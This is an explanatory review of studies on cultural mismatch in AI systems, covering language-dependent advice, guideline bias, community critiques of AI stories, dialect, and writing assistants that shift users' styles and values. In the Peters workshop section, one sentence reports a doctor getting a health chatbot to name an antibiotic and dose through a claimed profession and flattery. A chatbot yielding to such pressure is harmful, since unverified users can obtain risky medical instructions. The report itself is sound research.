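Advice that fits local norms isn't always good for the user. In one of the audit's dilemmas, a doctor has recommended therapy, but the user's family says it would bring shame on them. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026) tested how models judge a similar problem in English and Chinese. In the scenario, a friend says they can't concentrate and have no energy. The model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist.

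In the prompts, the friends were in either China or the United States, and the model had to answer as a person with that background would. Two models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each gave 100 answers for every combination of language and country.

Both models gave higher ratings for recommending a therapist in English than in Chinese. ChatGPT averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek averaged 70 and 46. These averages imply that DeepSeek gave about 73 for friends in the United States when asked in English, but about 36 for friends in China when asked in Chinese. ChatGPT's ratings of the depression itself hardly differed between English and Chinese (68 and 67).

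People appear to shift in the same direction. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment by Heller and others in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. DeepSeek's lower score in Chinese may therefore reflect local attitudes fairly accurately. But a bilingual student who happened to write in Chinese might be less likely to hear about treatment that could help.

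The experiment used a single short message and collected ratings out of 100 rather than advice. DeepSeek rated the depression at exactly 40 in all 200 of its Chinese answers, which looks more like a quirk of the setup than a judgment. The researchers doubt whether some of the smaller differences matter in practice.

Professional rules also differ between countries, and written guidelines make a mismatch easier to identify. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasize early MRI. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which American guidance conflicted with guidance from France, Britain, Canada or a European society, and asked models from three countries which scan to order.

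GPT-o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each chose the American option in 27 of the 30 cases. When the team translated the cases into French, the models still chose it in 24 to 26. But a French prompt only partly indicates which country's guideline applies, since some of the competing guidelines were British. The results are also weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in a hospital, because the researchers deliberately chose cases where guidelines conflict.

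In the next experiment, the researchers removed the ambiguity by naming the guideline to follow. The models followed American guidelines correctly in 77% to 87% of cases, but non-American ones in only 30% to 37%. When the researchers attached the full text of the guideline, the non-American figures rose to between 80% and 90%, so most of the failures came from not knowing the guidelines rather than from being unable to apply them.

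These three models date from 2025 or earlier. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, followed the American guideline in 19 of the 30 English cases and neither guideline in the other 11.

A doctor in Lille can look up the French rule and see that a model's answer breaks it. Family advice is harder to judge because no document sets out the norms, and an answer that sounds American to one French reader may sound sensible to another.

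### When a person disagrees with the norm

An eldest child might want to go abroad because they reject their relatives' view of duty. Comparing a model's advice only with a national average ignores this possibility. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) separates local norms from personal preferences by giving a model a norm and a preference that conflict, and asking which should prevail. For example, Indian dining etiquette may require guests to wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot.

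The six models differed widely in how often they chose personal preferences over norms. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, while Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm. Most models chose preferences more often when both people in the scene preferred to ignore the norm, but Mistral did not. Models also relaxed norms more often for health, identity or a direct style of speaking than for convenience.

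On average, the models allowed more personal choice in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced norms more in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. This might reflect real differences in how strictly people apply norms, such as those Gelfand describes between tight and loose societies. It also means that a young woman who wants to break a custom may get less support in Jakarta than in Toronto.

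The researchers then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of these situations. Participants said both what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. In Brazil and India, people were more willing to follow the preference themselves than they thought was socially appropriate. In South Africa and the United States, the opposite was true. The differences were modest overall.

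People agreed least about situations set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms look more negotiable, and that people have a simpler picture of distant cultures and judge them by it. If they are right, judges from elsewhere may be too confident about what a community expects.

People were more flexible than Qwen, GPT and Llama, which chose the norm more often than the participants did. DeepSeek and Mistral chose it about as often as the participants, and OLMo chose it much less often. Mistral's result is odd because it had almost always chosen the norm in the main test. The human comparison worded its questions differently, so a model's apparent rigidity may depend heavily on the wording.

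The models were worse at identifying the situations people disagree about. Borah and colleagues measured whether a model's answers varied more in situations where people's answers varied more, and the highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT. Telling a model to answer as a person of a particular country, age and gender moved some models closer to the human rates and others further away.

GPT-4o wrote the preferences, all the questions were in English, and five of the six models in the main test were small. The choice between norm and preference is also starker than in most real advice. A friend of the hungry guest might suggest asking the host whether everyone can start, which respects the custom and lets everyone eat while the food is hot, but the test doesn't allow that answer.

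## What do communities object to when they judge the outputs themselves?

Survey scores and etiquette tests reflect what researchers decided to measure. Several teams have instead shown people AI outputs about their own communities and asked what the outputs got wrong. Rida Qadri and colleagues did this early on with AI-generated images of South Asia. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) credits Qadri's work with showing that communities notice harms that standard evaluations miss.

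### Illustrated stories in five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* used stories about living with type 2 diabetes, which involves food, exercise, family life and visits to the clinic. GPT-4.1 generated 40 characters for each of five communities: the Hausa in northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, the AmaXhosa in South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Researchers from these communities checked the characters. Seven language models then wrote first-person stories about them, in Portuguese for Mozambique and in English elsewhere, and an image generator illustrated each story's four parts.

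Nineteen members of the communities judged 199 stories, each person rating only those about their own community. They highlighted the words and parts of pictures that influenced their judgment, marked each as fitting their community or not, and scored each story as a whole from 0 to 100. They then explained their reasoning in 15 group discussions, from which the researchers identified eight kinds of failure.

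Some stories contained plainly wrong details. In *substitution*, the model replaces something local with its equivalent from another community. For example, sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories for Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa readers. In *hallucination*, the model uses a real local term but invents what it means or how people use it. One story described umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food. Another advised boiling the Hausa dish tuwo shinkafa "instead of frying", although the Hausa participants said they would never fry it.

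In one *norm violation*, a character in a Mozambican story wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a participant called disrespectful. *Register conflation* means using the wrong variety of language or form of address. For example, the Portuguese in the Mozambican stories was fluent, but one participant noticed that it used the gerund as Brazilians do.

Other stories showed *forced insertion*, where a local detail is correct but has no real connection to the rest of the story. Participants said that a lone Kikuyu name felt "thrown in" because the details around it belonged to other cultures. Stories with *omission* had nothing obviously wrong but few local details. An AmaXhosa participant described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

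*Stereotyping* reduces a community to a few repeated images, for example if every family in the stories lived in the same kind of village hut. *Cross-modal inconsistency* is a conflict between text and picture, for example if a character described a city flat but the picture showed a farm. The study's method may have caused some of these conflicts, because the image generator made each new picture by lightly editing the previous one to keep characters recognizable. An old setting could therefore remain in the picture after the setting in the text had changed.

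| Community (shares calculated from counts in *Toward Cultural Alignment*) | Raters | Average score | Highlighted text that fitted | Highlighted image parts that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 96% | 85% |
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 89% | 87% |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 79% | 57% |
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 85% | 66% |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 72% | 67% |

The Xichangana raters accepted 72% of the text they highlighted but gave the stories an average score of only 24.5. A test that counted correct local details would have rated these stories far too highly. The scores can't be used to compare how well AI serves each community, because different people rated each set and the Mozambican stories were in a different language. The models that wrote the stories date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

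### Advice and lessons that ignore local conditions

Peters and colleagues studied health chatbots by holding eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and the UK. They left the 11 people in the pilot workshop out of the analysis. Participants made up stories about health conversations, then talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo playing a character from their story. The workshops therefore provide more evidence about what a health chatbot would have to take into account than about how well current ones answer.

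Participants in Argentina praised the chatbot for understanding local slang. One of their objections was unrelated to culture. A doctor got the chatbot to name an antibiotic and a dose by stating their profession and using flattery.

Many of the stories were about families. A participant in Lima said that clinics turn away older people who arrive alone, and that staff ask them, "Don't you have children?" If a chatbot told an elderly user there to book an appointment and go, the advice would be medically sound but might not work. Peters and colleagues argue that a health chatbot often has to consider a whole family, because relatives take part in the decision even when they are not in the conversation.

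They also imagine a chatbot recommending an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The user might complain that the chatbot knows nothing about life in Cuba. It makes little difference to the user whether the mistake comes from ignorance of culture or of infrastructure, but developers need to know, because a model with perfect knowledge of Cuban customs could still make it.

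Similar complaints come from services already in use. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers and subject experts from eight projects in health, farming, education and law. A developer of a lesson-planning tool for Indian schools said the AI often taught children about vitamins using foods such as Caesar salad, which rural pupils had never encountered. Users of VetBot, which advises farmers on animal health, said its voice sounded like "foreign Tamil spoken on BBC Radio".

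VetBot also failed to recognize some words that farmers in Tamil Nadu use for "fever". The developers added local variants to the prompt until there were too many to manage, then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. Teachers would not consider any of the lesson plans that departed from the official format, however good they were, because they had to submit them to their supervisors.

These are second-hand accounts from people who build or run the services, so they include only complaints that reached the project teams. Two of the paper's four authors had worked on three of the eight systems, though another author conducted the interviews. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues found that the projects had given no attention to subtler harms such as caste bias because they lacked time and resources. Users may therefore have had complaints about caste that these accounts don't include.

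### Communities within one country

National averages can't show how an AI system treats minorities in the country where it was built. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 US speakers of less widely supported varieties of English about speech recognition. Participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, those on the Gulf Coast were mostly Black or French Creole, those in Miami Beach were mostly Caribbean Hispanic or Black, and those in Tucson were mostly Native American.

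Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion was a problem for 54% of them, with the share ranging from 44% in Atlanta to 72% in Tucson. A Gulf Coast participant said that Siri called the wrong people because it didn't understand names with Black cultural roots. A Miami Beach participant of Guyanese heritage wanted "a Caribbean Alexa" that would know the creole and the culture. Others changed how they spoke, including another Gulf Coast participant who said, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

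Half of the participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, said they stopped using voice technology when it failed to understand them. Liang and Wassink take this to mean that they abandoned it altogether. But everyone in the study had reported using it regularly, so some may have meant that they gave up on a particular request. The Tucson figure also comes from only 25 people, recruited through a Yaqui cultural center and a university office for Native American students.

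*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system should answer people in their own variety of English. In the study, 498 speakers of African American English watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them with the help of AI suggestions. The suggestions were in standard American English for one video and African American English for the other.

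The main analysis covered the roughly 400 people who recognized the difference in language. They trusted the standard English version slightly more (*d* = 0.19) and had a clearer preference for it (*d* = 0.44). Comments about the African American English version were divided. One person said its answers "felt more like me talking", while another thought it sounded "like a joke and not natural". A third disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Some participants also called African American English improper, so the preference for standard English may partly reflect stigma against the dialect.

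Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages in African American English, some written by people and some by three language models. The participants found the models' passages as authentic as the human ones and did not consider them mocking.

In the first study, participants judged an assistant that addressed them in the dialect. In the second, they judged how models continued a Black speaker's words from an interview or social media post. People may accept a convincing written imitation of the dialect but dislike having a machine address them in it.

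Preferences also depend on the setting. In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, Sandoval and colleagues found that participants preferred mainstream English for formal uses such as email, were more open to African American English in casual ones, and often wanted to choose which was used. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better than standard ones, even among speakers of the dialect, but users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations.

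Indigenous communities may object to whose account of history a model gives. Zhao and colleagues held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi, where schools must include Hawaiian language and culture. To illustrate the problem, the researchers asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It answered that Hawaiians at first welcomed Cook, that tensions grew, and that his visit ended tragically with his death in 1779.

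The answer left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. The details it included were accurate, but the only tragedy it mentioned was Cook's death. The educators wanted tools that would show whether an answer gave a Western narrative or Native Hawaiian experience. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of its sources, since genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice.

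### What the benchmarks leave out

Existing tests measure problems similar to some of these complaints. A quiz on everyday knowledge, such as BLEnD, could detect a model's mistaken claim that Kikuyu families eat sadza. A test of social norms could include the rule about hats in hospitals. Image tests now also go beyond recognizing objects. In CulturalFrames, which *Toward Cultural Alignment* summarizes, pictures for ten countries missed cultural expectations 44% of the time, including expectations that the prompt only implied.

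Omission is much harder to test for. A benchmark that compares an answer with an expected one can detect only errors, and a generic story may contain none. The isolated Kikuyu name in a forced insertion would even count as a correct local detail. The answer about Cook would pass a check of each statement, because the complaint is about which facts it includes and emphasizes.

The usual measure of speech recognition, the *word error rate*, counts the words that a system gets wrong. If the system understands someone who has put on a "white voice", the score shows no errors and doesn't reflect the speaker's effort. Similarly, an assistant can score highly for authentic African American English even if a user didn't want it to speak that way. These measures also wouldn't have predicted that teachers would reject a good lesson plan for its format.

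An AI judge can read a whole story, so it might detect more than a quiz would. *Toward Cultural Alignment* had five models, including GPT-5.5, score the same stories using the human raters' rubric. The models' scores correlated closely with the Luo raters' scores (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa stories, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' average scores for the Xichangana stories were 36 to 45 points above the human average, so a developer who relied on them would have approved stories that the community's raters considered poor.

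### When members disagree

The African study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

agreement = *S* / (*S* + *R*),

where *S* is the variance between stories and *R* is the variance between different people's scores for the same story. It was 0.81 among the Hausa raters, between 0.60 and 0.63 among the Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa raters, and 0.33 among the Xichangana raters.

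The lowest figure is easy to misread because agreement falls when stories are similar in quality, even if raters differ no more on each one. Suppose raters typically differ by 10 points on the same story, so that *R* is 100. If the stories' quality has a standard deviation of 20, *S* is 400 and agreement is 0.8. If the standard deviation is 5, *S* is 25 and agreement is 0.2. The Xichangana scores varied little between stories. The raters agreed that the stories were poor and disagreed mainly about which were slightly better.

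Raters also noticed different faults. Only 19% of the distinct pieces of text marked as not fitting were marked by more than one rater. This suggests that a developer who consults one member of a community will miss many problems that others would find. It doesn't measure open disagreement, because a rater who left a phrase unmarked may have overlooked it rather than approved of it.

Discussion can reveal overlooked faults, but it can also push people towards a shared opinion. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) tried to collect individual judgments first. People from the same Indian state rated 16 images of a local artifact as fit to show in a tourism advertisement, in need of improvement or unfit, then discussed and ranked them as a group. But they posted their individual ratings in the meeting's chat, where early answers could have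 influenced later ones. The group from Tamil Nadu had four members.

How much a small sample matters depends on the complaint. One knowledgeable person can establish that umxhentso is a dance, but researchers would need to ask far more than four people to find out how many in Maputo would mind a hat in a hospital. Small groups can also leave out whole sections of a community. Both AmaXhosa raters were women in their late twenties, and all three Hausa raters were women in their thirties. *TALES* (2025), which sorted misrepresentations in AI-written stories about India into seven categories, relied on focus groups with nine people and surveys of 15, all from one academic institution. Older or rural Indians, or those who don't read English, might have raised other objections.

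Even a large and varied sample would not settle whose expectations should count. In Huancayo, Peru, a participant in Peters and colleagues' workshops said that husbands and in-laws often prevent women from seeing a doctor, especially if the doctor is a man. A chatbot that treated the family as the decision-maker might seem appropriate to the husband and in-laws but fail the woman who needed care.

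## What does a mismatch do to the people who use the system?

People who get an answer that doesn't suit them can correct it, ignore it or stop using the system. They can also accept it, sometimes without noticing the mismatch, and it may then affect what they write or what they consider important. Researchers have tested these effects mainly with writing assistants, because they can compare what people write with and without help.

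### Indian writers and a Western-leaning assistant

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen groups of 36 Indians and 29 Americans got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, and they could press Tab to accept them. The others wrote without help.

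The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian.

The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from accepted suggestions. Reliance averaged 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans. Indians took 278 seconds per text without suggestions and 180 with them, a saving of 35%. Americans took 232 seconds without them and 161 with them, a saving of 30%. The two savings did not differ significantly.

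Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second *for each suggestion they accepted*. This measure is misleading. Suppose two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other four. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, even if the suggestions saved neither of them any time.

The evidence that Indians had to correct the assistant more often is also weak. They changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, a gap about as large as the standard error of each figure. The difference was statistically significant because the researchers treated 100 resamplings of the same essays as independent data.

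To compare the texts themselves, they used another OpenAI model to turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and wording. The similarity of two texts with embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). Similarity also rose within each group, so some of the change comes from writers using the same assistant.

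The researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones to see which group's writing had shifted more. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American texts towards unassisted Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the paper reports no test of the difference between them. The Indian texts also contained more of the model's words, which alone would make them shift more.

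A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always choosing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, so the assistant must have affected more than the choice of topic. But its suggestions for the emails included stock phrases such as "finds you well", so both groups may have moved towards standard office English, which isn't quite the same as Indians adopting an American style.

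The texts about Diwali show how cultural detail can be lost. One participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who accepted several suggestions, mentioned "traditional Indian breakfast items" and a time of "happiness and warmth". The breakfast phrase describes the meal as an outsider would, since an Indian family would hardly think of its own breakfast as Indian. The second text does mention lamps and fireworks, and nothing in it is false. The researchers chose such pairs as illustrations and did not count how often the difference occurred.

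The evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weak. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, while it appeared in three essays by the 36 who had them. Indians made up 54% of the public figures chosen without suggestions and 44% of those chosen with them, but the share of participants who wrote about Christmas hardly differed. Because the groups were so small, Agarwal and colleagues say only that preferences may have changed.

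The Indian participants were also unusual in that they used an international crowdworking site in English, and 85% had a university degree. They might have written differently in Hindi or Tamil, or for Indian readers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer assistant given the writer's location might not suggest pizza first.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) used similar tasks and the same model with 149 people. Indians again relied on the suggestions more than Americans did (44% against 18%). The two groups modified suggestions about equally often, which is another reason to doubt that Indians had more to correct.

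Among participants who saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, those whose own answers differed more from the model's relied on it less. People may therefore resist an assistant whose values seem foreign. However, the analysis did not adjust for country, so the link could partly reflect other differences between Indians and Americans. The study also can't show whether AI brings Indian and American writing closer together, because every participant had AI suggestions.

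### Emails in an unfamiliar style

Agarwal and colleagues studied only one assistant, so they could not fully separate the effect of its cultural lean from the effect of sharing any assistant. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) gave the same writers drafts in two opposite styles. The 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one alone, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The emails asked for a favour, expressed disagreement or refused a task.

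The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and hedges, per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them than Americans when writing alone. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70 but the Americans' by only 0.53. The indirect draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90 and the Japanese participants' by only 0.23. An assistant that writes in a Japanese style would therefore change how Americans write, just as one that writes in an American style would change how Japanese people write.

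Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally misaligned drafts are more disruptive than aligned ones. This is true of the finished emails, but it may be mostly because participants kept so much of the drafts. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the emails came from the draft. Anyone who keeps that much of a draft will end up close to its style, and their writing will change most when the draft is least like what they usually write. The result doesn't show that people find an unfamiliar style more persuasive. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft (87%) than of the indirect one (90%), while Americans kept about the same amount of both.

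We don't know whether participants overlooked the unfamiliar style or noticed it and didn't mind. No boss read the emails, so the experiment can't show whether a blunt one would have damaged a working relationship. The analysis covers only people who asked for a draft both times, which 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans did. One American who declined said that writing from their own feelings was "more genuine".

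The researchers also chose the drafts that differed most in style. In their preliminary tests, models used more indirect language when prompted in Japanese than in English (10.5 markers per 100 words against 7.8). The direct draft for the favour came from an English prompt, and Japanese participants saw a translation. An employee in Osaka who prompts in Japanese would probably get a draft closer to local manners.

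### Values after a conversation

A chatbot might influence what people consider important as well as how they write. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote advice for the person in each. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a home two hours away.

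Participants handled the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

After each dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, to allow for people who rate everything highly, and calculated

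personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*) / 7 − (*C* + *T*) / 2.

Here *O* stands for openness to change, *E* for self-enhancement (achievement and power), *C* for conservation (tradition and security) and *T* for self-transcendence (concern for others). A positive score means a participant put personal values ahead of social ones.

All the groups began with a slightly more social than personal focus. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with the group that read the summary (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next task, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant, as personal focus had fallen back in the chatbot groups and risen a little in the comparison group.

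Participants' original ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, changed little. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement. How much participants liked the chatbot didn't predict how much their ratings shifted.

The experiment cannot show a cross-cultural effect, because all the participants were American. People in a community that puts family first might shift more, since they start further from the chatbot's apparent lean, or they might resist it. The direction of the shift fits the individualist lean that other researchers have reported in models' advice, but Rahman and colleagues did not establish that the chatbots emphasized personal considerations. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think about the dilemma could explain part of the effect.

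A brief shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. An eldest child who accepts a job abroad straight after talking to a chatbot can't easily reverse that decision an hour later. This is an inference, because participants advised strangers and the researchers did not score whether the advice favoured personal or social aims.

### Extra work, trust and giving up

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase to mean the work people do to make up for a system that doesn't fit their circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 52% reported cultural or linguistic problems, 43% reported problems with connections, devices or the cost of data, and 34% reported unreliable or locally irrelevant information. People responded, for example, by rephrasing their prompts or writing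 in a more Western tone so that the system would understand them.

People who had encountered unreliable information were more likely to check answers than those who had not (91.5% vs. 80.8%). People with more kinds of problems also tended to consult more sources, though the correlation was weak (0.147). Problems with connections or prompting had little or no link to checking, perhaps because checking facts does not solve them.

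Without a comparison group, the survey can't show how much of this work comes from cultural distance, since Americans also rephrase prompts and check answers. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* has the same limitation. It reports that teachers had to revise or supplement material that assumed an American classroom. In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues did compare two countries on the same tasks, and they found no significant difference in the time saved.

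There is little direct evidence that cultural distance makes people give up on AI. Many people in Liang and Wassink's survey said they stopped using voice technology when it misunderstood them, but they may have meant only for that request. Oyemike and colleagues report that some people gave up when an answer wasn't worth the cost of the data, which is an infrastructure problem.

Some people may keep using a chatbot but limit what they ask it. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14. The students used chatbots for immediate practical problems and preferred people for the deeper parts of adapting to a new country. They worried that chatbots lacked social nuance, and also that personal data could affect their visas. American students might equally prefer a friend for personal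 matters, so culture may not be the main reason.

The best evidence on trust comes from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment, in which participants played a game with real rewards and could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They entrusted practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002), although they sent the most humanlike version more messages.

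Brazilian participants reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked and wrote more like a person but showed no extra warmth. These country comparisons were exploratory and based on small groups.

The researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot was, not how well it fitted a culture, so it is still unclear whether people trust a culturally distant assistant less. Indians were the heavier users of an assistant that suggested pizza and Christmas, so cultural distance doesn't necessarily reduce reliance.

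### Will AI make cultures more alike?

Some researchers fear that these effects will accumulate. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that widespread use could erode diversity in language, perspectives and reasoning, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) raises a similar concern about styles of communication. Applied to cultures, the argument has four premises:

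1. Models lean in the same cultural direction.
2. People absorb this lean when they use the models.
3. The effect lasts when they work without AI.
4. The effects on individuals add up, so that societies differ less.

The evidence that models share a cultural lean is fairly good for values, where their survey answers broadly resemble those of people in rich Western countries, but weaker for manners. If models write more indirectly in Japanese than in English, their drafts will push Japanese employees less towards American directness than English-style drafts would.

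People clearly absorb a model's style, in that their finished texts contain its words, but the evidence that they absorb its values is weaker. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations, and their stated priorities shifted briefly. Rahman and colleagues also cite experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate and afterwards reported attitudes closer to that side. Most didn't notice the influence. But researchers had built those assistants to take a side, which is different from a general cultural lean.

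Results are mixed on whether the effects last. The shift in values disappeared within a single session. But Teng and others, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

Some studies of creativity have found that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students took part in a seven-day experiment and a follow-up survey 30 days later. Students who had used ChatGPT lost their creative advantage when they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people given strategies by a language model produced less varied ideas both while using it and afterwards. In a larger experiment, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity,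 Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), seeing AI ideas had no effect on how creative people's own ideas were, though this result concerns the quality of ideas more than their similarity. None of these findings shows people moving towards a particular culture.

AI assistants could make people's writing more alike even if the effect ends when people stop using them. If employees in Osaka accept a direct draft every morning, their emails will be direct for as long as they use the assistant, whatever their own habits. A lasting effect is necessary only for the claim that people will write or think differently after they stop using AI.

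The idea that individual effects add up has the least support. Shifting everyone in the same direction doesn't by itself make them more alike. If everyone's personal focus rises by 0.4 points, the differences between them stay the same. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, three chatbots moved people in the same direction, but neither the participants' advice nor the order of their values became detectably more alike. By the last task, however, people in the chatbot groups differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

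Two societies would converge only if people in the one further from the model moved towards it more than people in the other. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in English essays, but the difference was small, and no comparable study has tested whether the same happens with values.

Researchers have proposed two ways the effects could spread beyond individual users. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive AI-written emails will gradually change what they consider polite. Agarwal and colleagues add that AI-assisted writing will enter the training data of later models and strengthen their lean. Both are plausible, but neither study tested them.

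In 2026, Japanese and American employees still wrote clearly different emails when they worked without AI. The difference has survived so far, but it is unknown whether it is shrinking, because nobody had measured it the same way before AI assistants became common. Repeating the unassisted task every few years with both heavy and rare users of AI would start to show whether their own writing habits are changing.

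## Can the mismatch be reduced, and should it always be?

If a model has learned how people in a country live but doesn't use that knowledge by default, naming the country should improve its answers. If it never learned this, or if tuning pushed it away from some values, developers would have to train it on something new. Trying a remedy therefore also tests an explanation of the mismatch.

### Naming the country

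Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", as an American would. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answers "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and tests seven models on questions with a local and an American answer, such as which of two names is more likely. Most models scored at least 10 percentage points higher when the question was in English and included "I live in Turkey" (or Russia, France or Bangladesh, for example) than when it was in the local language and named no country.

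That comparison changes the language as well as the context, so weak Turkish or Bengali could explain part of the gap. But the gap became much smaller when the researchers added a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, which can't have improved the model's Bengali.

Evidence from inside a model fits this explanation. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a simple classifier using Gemma-2-9B's internal representations scored 53% at identifying which of 22 countries a statement came from, where chance was 4.5%. Yet when prompts didn't name a country, 60% of the model's answers were closest to the United States or the UK. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports the same pattern for cues in a conversation.

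Two studies from December 2025 tested how cultural prompting affects the values models express. Both gave models Hofstede's questionnaire and added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's on six dimensions. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models with the United States and China. They gave the questionnaire in English and in Chinese, with and without cultural prompting.

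| Average distance per model, calculated from the study's totals | To the United States | To China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 109 | 225 |
| English, that country named | 114 | 158 |
| Chinese, no country named | 145 | 191 |
| Chinese, that country named | 143 | 177 |

Naming China in English helped more than switching to Chinese or doing both. But even then, at a distance of 158, the models were further from China than they were from the United States without either change. Naming the country closes part of the gap, but the rest needs another explanation.

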